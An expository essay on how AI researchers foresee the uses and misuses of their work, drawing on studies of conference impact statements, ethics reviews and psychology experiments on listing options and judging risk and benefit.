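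Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Some listed only benefits. Others described benefits at length and added a caveat near the end, for example that any method of this type could have military uses. Authors who saw no consequences often copied a sentence the conference had offered as a model: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

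The most common topic was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed effects on media, such as fake news. Efficiency is not obviously an effect on society, and authors often didn't explain who would gain from a faster method, although a few pointed out that it would save energy or make surveillance cheaper. About 64% of statements mentioned who the work might affect, but some only named a field such as health care. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, and these were rarely more specific than "immediate" or "long-term". A reader would find it very hard to estimate how often anyone would use the work for a given purpose.

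Some authors argued that their method was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved on existing ones. This marginal-risk argument is often right for a single paper, but if everyone in a field makes it, nobody accounts for the combined harm of many small improvements.

### From statement to checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS made the impact statement optional, asked authors to concentrate on negative effects, and added a checklist. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 33%. In a random sample of 231 of these, 36% discussed positive impacts despite the new instruction, usually alongside negative ones.

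About 14% of the sample mentioned malicious users, and the same few misuses recurred, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. OpenAI had listed misleading news and impersonation as possible misuses of GPT-2 two years earlier. These misuses are real, but an author can copy them from other papers without thinking about what is new in their own. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2% had carried one out. Authors often left the problem to practitioners or future research.

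The current checklist again includes a question about positive and negative impacts, as its tenth item. Its guidelines give examples of harms, including disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, but none of benefits. They also limit how remote a harm authors need to consider. Someone who improves an image generator could mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a better general way to train neural networks need not mention that it would speed up the training of deepfake models. This limit saves authors from writing pages of remote possibilities, but it also means they need to list the fewest harms for the most widely useful methods, even though those methods can contribute to the most misuses.

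The eleventh item asks what safeguards the authors have put in place for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. For example, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, propose a way to weight the questions in AI tests by their value to society. They answered "N/A", explaining in two sentences that they release only rankings and code, which add no risk of misuse beyond that of the public datasets. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, present a statistical method for finding out whether an AI system fails for some group of cases from a small number of tests. They also answered "N/A", in one sentence.

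Both answers fit the question, which covers models and datasets but not methods. But a method can also be a capability. An attacker might use an efficient search for an AI system's weak points, though the attacker would have many other tools and the risk is probably small. In their answers on broader impacts, Zhou and colleagues warned that people could mistake a weak audit for proof that a system is robust, and Haupt and colleagues warned that their weighting could entrench one view of social value. Both warnings are thoughtful and specific to the work, but neither is about deliberate misuse. Two papers are too few to show how common such answers are.

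### What authors change after an objection

A reviewer who notices that a paper omits a harm can ask the authors to discuss it. Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, and only 6% recommended removing any. One reviewer asked the authors to remove an example of an attack. When authors replied, they always accepted at least some of the suggestions. But the dataset contains few rejected papers, and a promise made while reviewers are still deciding is weak evidence that the authors will follow through.

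In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed what happened to such promises at ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Reviewers there flagged 107 submissions for ethics review in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The researchers traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each to see whether the authors had changed what the reviewers objected to.

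Of the 446 papers, 217 showed no relevant change. In another 153, about a third, researchers mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a limitation or a paragraph about harms, and left the work itself as it was. In the remaining 76, or 17%, they changed their methods or procedures, such as by removing names from data or restricting access to it.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. Reviewers at the next conference might never learn of the objection, especially since usually only one reviewer had raised it. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

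The 17% may understate the effect of review, because the study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It may also overstate the effect, since some of the 76 may have changed for unrelated reasons. Some objections were presumably wrong, and it was reasonable to ignore those. Even so, authors who have already collected the data and run the experiments have strong reasons to change only the text.

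### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review moves the question to the start of a project. The university's AI institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund but releases the money only after the researchers complete the review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the panel considered 41 proposals.

Each applicant writes a statement, about a page or longer, on the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. At least two academics read it, one from a field close to the project and one from a different field. They can approve the proposal, ask for further work, or, in rare cases, recommend against funding. The statement covers only harms because the applicant has already argued for the benefits in the grant proposal.

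Early applicants named risks and then argued that the risks were unlikely, much as their incentives would suggest. The organisers added a second question, which asks what principles researchers in the field should follow to reduce each risk and how the project's design would apply them. Applicants can no longer complete the form by playing down the harm. Adding this question seems better than asking applicants to list more harms, though it could also tempt them to name only risks they know how to reduce.

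One team that planned to measure stress at work said repressive governments and oppressive employers might misuse its system, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific measures. After a meeting and another exchange, the researchers agreed to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other developers, but they would do little to stop an employer who didn't care about privacy.

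For 26 of the 35 smaller grants, the panel raised risks that the applicants had missed. Researchers had mentioned dual use in 10 statements, and the panel raised it as a new issue in 8 cases. Applicants may have missed risks partly because of the short form, which several found vague, and partly because people find it hard to criticise their own plans. One engineer described the task as trying to "poke holes in your own story".

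Expecting outside review seems to have helped even before the panel gave any feedback. Another engineer said the team didn't want to be embarrassed by missing obvious harms, so they spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use the technology. Most NeurIPS authors in the earlier survey had spent less time than that on their statements.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. All the respondents said they would submit to it again, although some only if they had to. In follow-up interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a specific change, and one had rethought the main research question to put privacy first. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work.

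These results aren't comparable with the 17% at ICLR, which looks much worse, because the Stanford figure is what researchers said about themselves, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared documents. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of attitudes before the review, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, so the first year shows what researchers will do to get their funding released, but not how often the panel would refuse it. The most convincing evidence for asking early comes from a researcher who said the panel's points might have changed the project if the data had not already been collected.

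By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI reported that deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%. One team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the statement's template, the researchers realised that somebody could use the program to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

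The review has been less helpful for weighing concerns against benefits. A medical researcher told the interviewers that the hard part was judging how important a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it, and that the panel had not helped with either.

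## How people think of uses and why they stop early

Applicants at Stanford had an incentive to leave out risks, but people also write short lists when they have every reason to be thorough, such as when they list what they want from their next job. Psychologists usually explain that people search their memory as they write a list, and stop long before they run out of things they could recall. Most of their experiments don't involve technology, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to release decisions.

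### A search of memory

*Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarizes three years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma. The researchers gave people a few facts and asked for every plausible explanation. For example, people saw some of the courses a student had taken and listed what the student might be majoring in. The facts bring associated ideas to mind. People seem to search their memory with only two or three of the facts, even when they have six, and then quickly check each idea against the rest. If an idea conflicts with a fact, they drop it and search again.

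In an early experiment, people mostly added an idea only if it was a close rival to the best one they already had. Gettys and colleagues call this a search for "leading contenders". It suits a mechanic who needs to find one fault, but it is a poor way to list misuses, because the harms from different misuses add up. Someone who has already listed "biological weapons" may not bother to add fake product reviews, even if they would be far more common.

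The first idea also affects which ones follow. In one experiment, people guessed what kind of place had unusual smells, opened only during business hours and received only short visits. Those who had first seen the suggestion "bakery" tended to add restaurants and flower shops, while those who had seen "dump" tended to add chemical plants and sewage works. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes a similar effect with stories. People first wrote a story in which a young man's car dealership succeeded or failed because of either his personality or the economy. They then wrote at least five more stories about the business, and kept returning to the cause they had started with. Similarly, a team that first thinks of scam emails may go on to list other scams.

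Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, studied how people's ideas change as they keep looking for options. They gave 477 people a series of predicaments, such as a partner who needs medicine they can't afford, and asked them for six or eight things they could do in each. They used language models to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. People's first answers were the most alike, and later answers diverged. People also rated their own later answers as worse. Towards the end, their answers to unrelated problems became more alike. For example, one person suggested doing nothing both for a friend trapped in a crevice and for a different problem.

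Stopping early often makes sense for someone choosing what to do, because the best ideas tend to come first and each further one takes more effort. It works less well for a group that wants a complete list. If five colleagues each write down the first three uses they think of, their lists will probably overlap a lot, and they may wrongly conclude from this agreement that they have found every use. This may partly explain why so many NeurIPS authors named deepfakes and fake news.

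### Objects and their usual functions

An object's usual purpose is a strong cue that can keep people from thinking of other uses, an effect called functional fixedness. The psychologist Karl Duncker showed this in a classic experiment in the first half of the twentieth century, though his groups were very small. He asked people to fix small candles to a door at eye level using tacks and some small boxes. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. Everyone solved the problem when the boxes were empty, but fewer than half did when the boxes held the candles, tacks and matches, because people then saw the boxes as containers.

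J. P. Guilford and colleagues later developed the Alternate Uses test to measure people's ability to get past an object's usual function. It asks people to think of as many uses as they can for common objects, such as a coat hanger. Of the standard psychological tests, it is the closest to writing a use list.

Gettys and colleagues suggest that the test draws on two skills. The first is noticing an object's properties: a coat hanger is metal, long and thin, it bends, and it doesn't burn at household temperatures. The second is thinking of uses for those properties. Something long, thin and bendable could open a locked car door, and something long that doesn't burn could toast marshmallows. The researchers wrote a separate version of the test for each skill and found that both skills helped people think of explanations, but the second helped far more. Scores on the ordinary test correlated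 at 0.51 with how well people thought of explanations, while general intelligence was only weakly related to it.

Suppose a company builds a voice-cloning model for dubbing films, and the model needs only a short recording and works live. Someone who starts from those two properties can think of uses that someone who starts from "dubbing tool" may miss, such as telephone fraud or letting a patient who is losing the ability to speak keep their own voice.

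### Forgetting one's own objectives

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people about their own objectives, meaning what they wanted to achieve by a decision. This largely ruled out the possibility that people left things off their lists simply because they didn't know about them.

In the first study, business students imagined choosing where to take their MBA and tried to list every objective that mattered to them. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "geographic location", and matched the ticked items to their own list. Any ticked item without a match was an objective they cared about but had not thought of.

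The second study repeated this with executive MBA students, who ranked their top ten objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. In the third, students were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

| Decision | People | Relevant objectives listed unaided (average) | Recognised only on the master list (average) |
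|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, ranked a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, after a week's thought | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every study, people missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. Many of the missed objectives were important to them. In the first study, 71% missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% missed their most important one. In the second, the figures were 79% and 35%.

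Bond and colleagues found that the students who had listed the fewest objectives did not recognise the most new ones, as they should have if laziness explained the omissions. The internship study also provides some evidence that students weren't ticking items on the master list just because they sounded sensible. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, not much below the 7.4 they gave to those they had thought of, but gave only 4.7 to an objective that few of them had ticked. If anything, the study overstates how many objectives students thought of themselves, because they matched their own items to the master list rather freely. One claimed that "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" covered the chance to meet senior managers.

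The studies don't show that anyone would have chosen a different school or internship with a fuller list. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on the quality of the decisions.

They also describe a case at Seagate, a maker of disc drives. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate set objectives for a new software company it was putting together from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about subjects they had covered only lightly, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. Each executive had named 14 of them on average, or 36%, and the individual lists ranged from 8 to 23.

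### Missing details and missing categories

A person who names 36% of the items on a list may still have covered most of its subjects. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) measured both kinds of coverage. They asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could keep attracting talented and motivated students. The students worked until they said they had run out of ideas, then the experimenter asked them to continue until they ran out again. Most took about an hour and a half.

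The 12 students suggested 180 different actions between them, and each student thought of 26 on average. The researchers sorted the actions into a tree with five broad categories at the top, such as motivating students and faculty, and specific suggestions at the bottom, such as offering a writing seminar. Nine students had at least one idea in every category, and the other three missed only the category of improving life outside academic work. On average, a student's ideas covered 95% of the categories but only 14% of the actions.

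The Seagate executives did less well on categories. Bond and colleagues sorted the executives' objectives into eight groups, and the average executive covered about five. All 12 named an objective about building the best software organisation, but only one named a contribution to society, even though Keeney's prompts included society. The category that the graduate students sometimes missed was also rather remote from the question as they heard it. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that people are most likely to miss whole categories at the edge of the subject.

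Overlooking a whole category is usually worse for a release decision than overlooking one example within a category. Somebody watching for faked social media posts from GPT-2 might also have noticed fake product reviews, but would have had no reason to look for biased language, which a model can produce for a user who means no harm. A missed example can still matter a great deal if it is much more harmful than the rest of its category.

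The 95% figure also calls for caution, because five categories are easy to cover and a finer division would have produced a lower figure. More importantly, the researchers built the tree from the students' own answers, so it could not include a category that none of the 12 thought of.

### Experts, payment and confidence

The Oklahoma experiments give developers little reason to expect longer lists from experts. Gettys and colleagues report a study in which professional mechanics and undergraduates who knew something about cars listed possible causes of a breakdown. The mechanics averaged 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43, while everyone together thought of about 18. In another study, professional course advisers and students listed possible majors. The advisers' lists had a 51% chance of including the right major, and the students' lists had a 48% chance. A list of all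 but the least likely majors would have had an 89% chance.

The mechanics may have had good reason to stop at three causes, since the researchers could not tell how plausible the remaining ones were. The advisers' result is harder to explain this way, because enrolment records showed how likely each major was.

The graduate students in psychology did much better than the undergraduates in earlier experiments. Because they were experts on their own department, Engelmann and Gettys gave them a second problem on which they had no special knowledge. It asked how a Canadian student who had run out of money and could not legally work might get by. The graduate students covered an average of 5.0 broad categories, against 3.2 for undergraduates, and scored about twice as high on the Alternate Uses test. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that a talent for producing varied ideas was the more likely cause,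 but they did not settle whether expertise also helped. The undergraduates' result also shows that ordinary groups can miss whole categories.

Gettys describes a series of experiments in which students suggested solutions to the parking shortage at the University of Oklahoma. A typical student produced 11 ideas, two or three of them good, while the pooled list had at least 25 good ones. Almost two-thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time, but only 7% suggested the highest-rated idea, improving public transport. Paying people made little difference. In a follow-up, the researchers offered one group up to a dollar for each idea, depending on its quality, and another group 50 cents for any idea. Those paid for quality did about as well as an unpaid group and those paid for quantity did somewhat better, but a typical student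 still had only two or three good ideas.

More time didn't help much either. The 12 graduate students had another week to think about their department, and each added 2.3 actions on average to the 30 they had already given, counting duplicates.

People also fail to notice how much is missing. When the researchers asked students how many good solutions to the parking problem they had not thought of, they typically said about three, but the pooled list contained more than 20. The mechanics and undergraduates were also overconfident about their lists of causes. If all of their estimates had been right, the probabilities of the causes on the pooled list would have added up to about 5, when the total can't exceed 1. Gettys and colleagues think people judge how much is missing by trying to think of more, so when their memory fails, they list too little and also believe the list is complete.

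A developer's sense of having covered everything is therefore rather poor evidence that they have. Developers also have a reason to use outside help or a set procedure, since more effort from the same person achieves so little.

### From objectives to uses

These people were thinking about what they wanted, what somebody should do, or what had caused something, rather than listing the uses of a technology. There are reasons to expect developers to do either better or worse.

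At a large developer, many employees may work on a release for months, and they can consult earlier policies, reports of misuse and outside testers. The company's list of uses is therefore more like the pooled list of 180 actions than one student's list of 26. But colleagues who share an office and a background will also share many of their first ideas, so each additional person may add few new ones.

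Developers have the disadvantage of thinking about other people's purposes. A business student who forgets an objective still has it in memory and recognises it on sight. Somebody who has never worked in a warehouse or committed fraud may not know what a warehouse manager or a fraudster would want, in which case searching their memory won't help. Recognition is also less useful to developers, because they still have to guess whether anyone would try a suggested misuse, while the student can be certain that an item on the master list matters.

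More users also think of more uses. Twelve people working on one problem produced about seven times as many different actions as the average person among them. Once a model has millions of users, each with their own problems, they will explore far more possibilities than any staff could, and some will deliberately look for what the developer missed.

Ideas may also come to mind in a different order when people list uses of a capability. Srinivasan and colleagues found that people choosing their own actions think of good options first. The same paper mentions a theory that people facing uncertain events tend to think too much about extreme outcomes, both good and bad. If this applies here, lists of uses would include too many cures and catastrophes and too few of the ordinary uses in between.

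Like the business students, people who list a capability's uses probably stop early, miss some that matter and think their lists are more complete than they are. The percentages probably differ, though, so the students missing half of their objectives doesn't mean that a company's list is missing half of the uses.

### What computer scientists foresee

The closest direct evidence comes from *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a study based on interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities whose work had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. The researchers asked about unintended consequences, which they defined to include both good and bad effects, even those somebody had foreseen, but their analysis concentrates on the bad ones.

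All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, and 18 had already experienced at least one in their own work. But none looked for them as a regular part of their research. They did so when a form required it, when a colleague happened to raise a concern, or after something had gone wrong. Four said they spent no time on it. None had used any existing brainstorming tools, such as sets of cards with prompts for designers.

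These researchers had often never started thinking about how their work might be used. Many blamed the pressure to publish quickly and the lack of a procedure to follow. Some relied on their university's ethics board, which reviews risks to study participants but not the later effects on society. Junior researchers left this thinking to their supervisors, and several senior ones assumed that students had learned about it in ethics classes.

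Others saw no need to search, because they meant well. "Researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful," one said. Another, whose research aimed to reduce an existing problem, thought ethical concerns didn't seem to apply. This reasoning confuses the developer's purpose with the user's. It resembles functional fixedness, in that the intended use keeps people from thinking of others, but the interviews can't show whether the same mental process is involved.

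Researchers also underestimated how many people would use their work. One team put a demonstration of its system online and expected little interest, since few people usually try research prototypes. The public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and one of the researchers spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter. The team could probably have imagined that somebody would try to trick the system, but they misjudged how many people would. They failed as much at estimating the amount of use as at listing the possible uses.

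A language researcher argued that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale would probably have used a different model. That may well have been true, but many of the others gave similar reasons for not worrying, and none could say when their research would become important enough to examine.

The interviews covered only 20 people, all from research universities in one region, so they can't establish how common these habits are. People may also remember surprises better than risks they anticipated and avoided, though one student did recall a supervisor who rejected an idea because of its possible harmful uses.

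### Imagined users and inventive ones

To list uses, a developer has to picture users, and the easiest person to picture is oneself. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich calls this the "I-methodology". Designers set aside their professional role, ask what they would want as an ordinary customer, and treat the answer as information about customers in general. In an earlier study, Akrich described a solar lighting kit that French designers had made for poorer countries. They thought users might damage the kit by tampering with it, so they gave it fixed-length wires and non-standard plugs, but they did not consider that the wires might be the wrong length for some users' rooms.

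Some of the computer scientists had run into the same problem. One told Do and colleagues that a team without much diversity had produced something users found "deeply offensive". That scientist now works with more varied teams and involves users in the design. Another had learned a great deal from working with a disabled researcher on technology for disabled people.

Asking the same people to imagine being somebody else may not help them think of more possibilities. In an experiment Gettys describes, students read about guerrillas who had taken hostages in a French embassy, then tried to list everything the French government might do. Some played the government, some the guerrillas and some the hostages, but the role had little or no effect on their answers. Gettys acknowledges that a laboratory exercise may not capture a real crisis. But the result would also make sense if students playing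 guerrillas still searched their own memories, which lacked what a guerrilla would know.

Users know things that designers don't, and they start with a problem and look for a tool, whereas a developer starts with a tool and tries to think of problems it could solve or cause. In the 1970s, the economist Eric von Hippel examined 111 innovations in scientific instruments and found that users, not manufacturers, had invented, built and first tested about 80% of those that users considered important. Many of these were improvements to an instrument rather than new uses for it. The inventors were scientists who could rebuild their own equipment, whereas someone who wants a language model to do something new often only needs to describe the task.

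## How a written list changes the judgement of benefit and risk

A developer who knows that a list of uses is incomplete could still decide well by allowing enough for the missing uses, but people in experiments allow far too little for missing items. The layout of a list also changes how people judge the items on it. These experiments were about cars, power stations and elections, and no participant was deciding whether to release anything.

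### What the list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something could go wrong, with broad causes as branches and specific causes beneath them. Engineers use these diagrams to estimate the risks of complex systems. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) describes experiments on whether people notice when part of a tree is missing.

The tree listed reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a catch-all, "all other problems". Some students saw this version, while others saw one of two shorter versions, each missing three branches. Everyone was told that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

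Someone who sees a shortened tree should add the missing branches' share to the catch-all. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers. The last column of the table is the sum of the shares that people with the full tree gave to the catch-all and to the branches the others could not see.

| People and missing branches | Catch-all, full tree | Catch-all, shortened tree | What it should have been |
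|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting, ignition, mischief) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students (battery, fuel, engine) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics (starting, ignition, mischief) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who could not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches blamed the battery for 43% of failures, while those who saw the full tree blamed it for 26%. If the first group had forgotten that the missing branches existed and divided their share proportionally among the rest, the battery would have received 43% and the catch-all 13%. Their answers matched these figures almost exactly. Nobody in the experiment knew the true percentages, so the results show that the groups gave inconsistent answers, but not which group was closer to the truth.

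The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics more than tripled their estimate for the catch-all, while the students didn't quite double theirs. However, only 29 mechanics took part. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found a similar bias among hospitality managers in 1988. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing. Expertise therefore seems to help people allow for missing items, though it did little to help the Oklahoma mechanics list more of them.

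In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. This result is more relevant to a release decision, because the harms from a model don't have to add up to 100%. If a misuse is missing from the list, the total harm looks smaller, which favours release, while a missing benefit favours withholding. The remaining items also look more important than they should, so a developer may spend too much on safeguards against the misuses it has listed.

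### Why the catch-all stays small

A small catch-all could be sensible. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, in which case they are trusting an expert and haven't forgotten anything. Some causes also fit under more than one branch. Stolen petrol, for example, might be classed as mischief or as a fuel problem. If the tree shows no mischief branch, readers will put the theft under fuel, and the catch-all rightly stays the same.

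The third explanation is availability. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and "all other problems" brings far fewer to mind than "battery" does.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the underestimation. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted causes into branches. Availability was a general problem, and ambiguous causes added to it. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

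Asking people to fill the catch-all with examples may not increase the share they give it, even if that share is small because the catch-all brings little to mind. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons was harder, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, people with little knowledge of the subject relied on how easy the search felt, whereas people with more knowledge relied on the reasons they had recalled.

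A developer who asks non-specialists for twenty more uses of a model could make them more confident that the list is complete, while the same exercise might make specialists more cautious.

### Splitting one line into six

Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that people gave a branch more importance when it was shown as two separate ones. Adding detail beneath the branches had only small effects. If the same is true of use lists, a developer who adds three examples under "fraud" will change readers' judgement less than one who gives each kind of fraud its own line.

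*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general account of why splitting matters. In this theory, people attach a probability to a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

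s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that someone splits A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, which don't overlap and together cover the same ground. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because the parts can remind people of possibilities that the broad description didn't bring to mind. Splitting A therefore raises its judged probability or leaves it unchanged, and splitting B lowers A's probability or leaves it unchanged.

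Suppose a committee is asked whether the most important use of a voice-cloning model in its first year will be harmful or beneficial. The list has one line for harms and one for benefits, and the members see 3 units of support for each. They judge the probability of harm to be

3 / (3 + 3) = 50%

A colleague then replaces the line for harms with six: bank fraud, fake ransom calls, impersonating politicians, harassment, fooling voice-based logins and faking evidence. If each receives 1 unit of support, the total for harm rises to 6, and the judged probability becomes

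6 / (6 + 3) = 67%

Now reverse it. Harms go back to one line, and the colleague splits benefits into dubbing, speech for patients who are losing their voices, audiobooks, language lessons, restored recordings and characters in games. With 1 unit for each benefit, the judged probability of harm falls to

3 / (3 + 6) = 33%

The units are invented, but the example shows that the arrangement of a written list can make the same model look twice as likely to do harm. Splitting both sides brings the answer back to 50%, but only because the example gives both sides the same increase.

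Real lists are often lopsided. Safety frameworks mostly cover harms, which pushes readers towards withholding a capability. Launch posts with many product ideas and a short paragraph about risk push them towards releasing it.

Support theory also explains the small catch-all, because removing a branch in effect merges it into "all other problems". The averages in the table give a rough estimate of how much support is lost this way. With the full tree, students gave 46.8% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches and the catch-all combined, and 53.3% to the other three branches, a ratio of 0.88. With the shortened tree, the ratio of the catch-all to the same three branches was only 0.16. If support for those three branches stayed the same, the catch-all kept about 19% of the support its contents had when listed separately. The estimate is also 19% for the other shortened tree, and about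 35% for the mechanics. The groups were small, so the close match between the two student figures may be partly luck.

The theory isn't exactly right. It implies that the judged probabilities of two opposites add up to 100%, so a committee that gives harm 67% should give benefit 33%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%. A committee might therefore get somewhat different results if it asks how likely benefit is rather than how likely harm is.

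Tversky and Koehler found that splitting inflates judgements of probability more than judgements of frequency. That is a reason to ask how many of 1,000 users would do something rather than how likely a user is to do it. Asking for frequencies won't remove the problem, though, since the students judging the car were already estimating failures out of every 100.

Splitting can also improve a judgement, because a committee member who reads "fake ransom calls" may consider a real danger for the first time. But the overconfident estimates in the Oklahoma experiments suggest that people who judge a long list of harms one at a time may overestimate the total as badly as they would underestimate it from a short list.

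### Liking a technology and judging it safe

Omission and splitting affect the harms and the benefits separately, but people's opinion of a technology's benefits also affects how risky they think it is. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judge an activity or technology to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. The pattern held on two measures and was linked to a person's overall evaluation of the technology.

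Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic. For example, someone who likes nuclear power will judge it both more useful and safer than someone who dislikes it does.

Another possible explanation for the pattern was that people asked about risk might subtract the benefit from the risk and report the net figure. Weighing the two takes longer than consulting a feeling, so the first experiment varied the time allowed. In it, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and cigarettes, for their risk and benefit to society. About half had as long as they wanted. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until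 they answered.

For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk ratings fell in a straight line as benefit ratings rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The average across items was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 for the hurried students and 0.07 for the others. When the researchers instead calculated each person's correlation across the items, the difference between the groups was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline statistically significant.

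The link was weak for most items when people took their time, which is mildly reassuring for release decisions. A committee with several weeks to decide is more like the unhurried students, but someone approving a release the night before launch may not be.

The second experiment tested cause and effect. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the student's group, all three texts argued that risk was high, risk was low, benefit was high or benefit was low. The texts about risk were meant to give no information about benefit, and vice versa.

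One text described the nuclear industry's good safety record and close regulation. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Across the three technologies and four kinds of text, the changes in risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.75.

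That correlation uses group averages, and individuals were much less consistent. The text changed the targeted rating as intended only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

### A larger replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the expected effect on the rating they didn't discuss:

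| What the text argued | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 (a rise was expected) |

The replication makes the basic effect much more convincing, but Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that feelings caused it. People may instead interpret "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", which would make the two questions nearly the same.

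If the effect carries over to release decisions, a persuasive account of a model's benefits favours release both directly and by making the model seem safer. A frightening account of its misuses also makes its benefits seem smaller, which further favours withholding it. In the replication, arguing that the risk was high changed the benefit rating more than arguing that the benefit was high changed the risk rating. This suggests a slight push towards withholding when the two accounts are equally strong.

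This last inference is shaky because a use list usually includes both benefits and harms, and the researchers analysed answers from people who had read about only one of the two. One group in the British sample had read about both, but the researchers excluded it because they could not use it to test the effect of one on the other.

### When benefit and risk really are related

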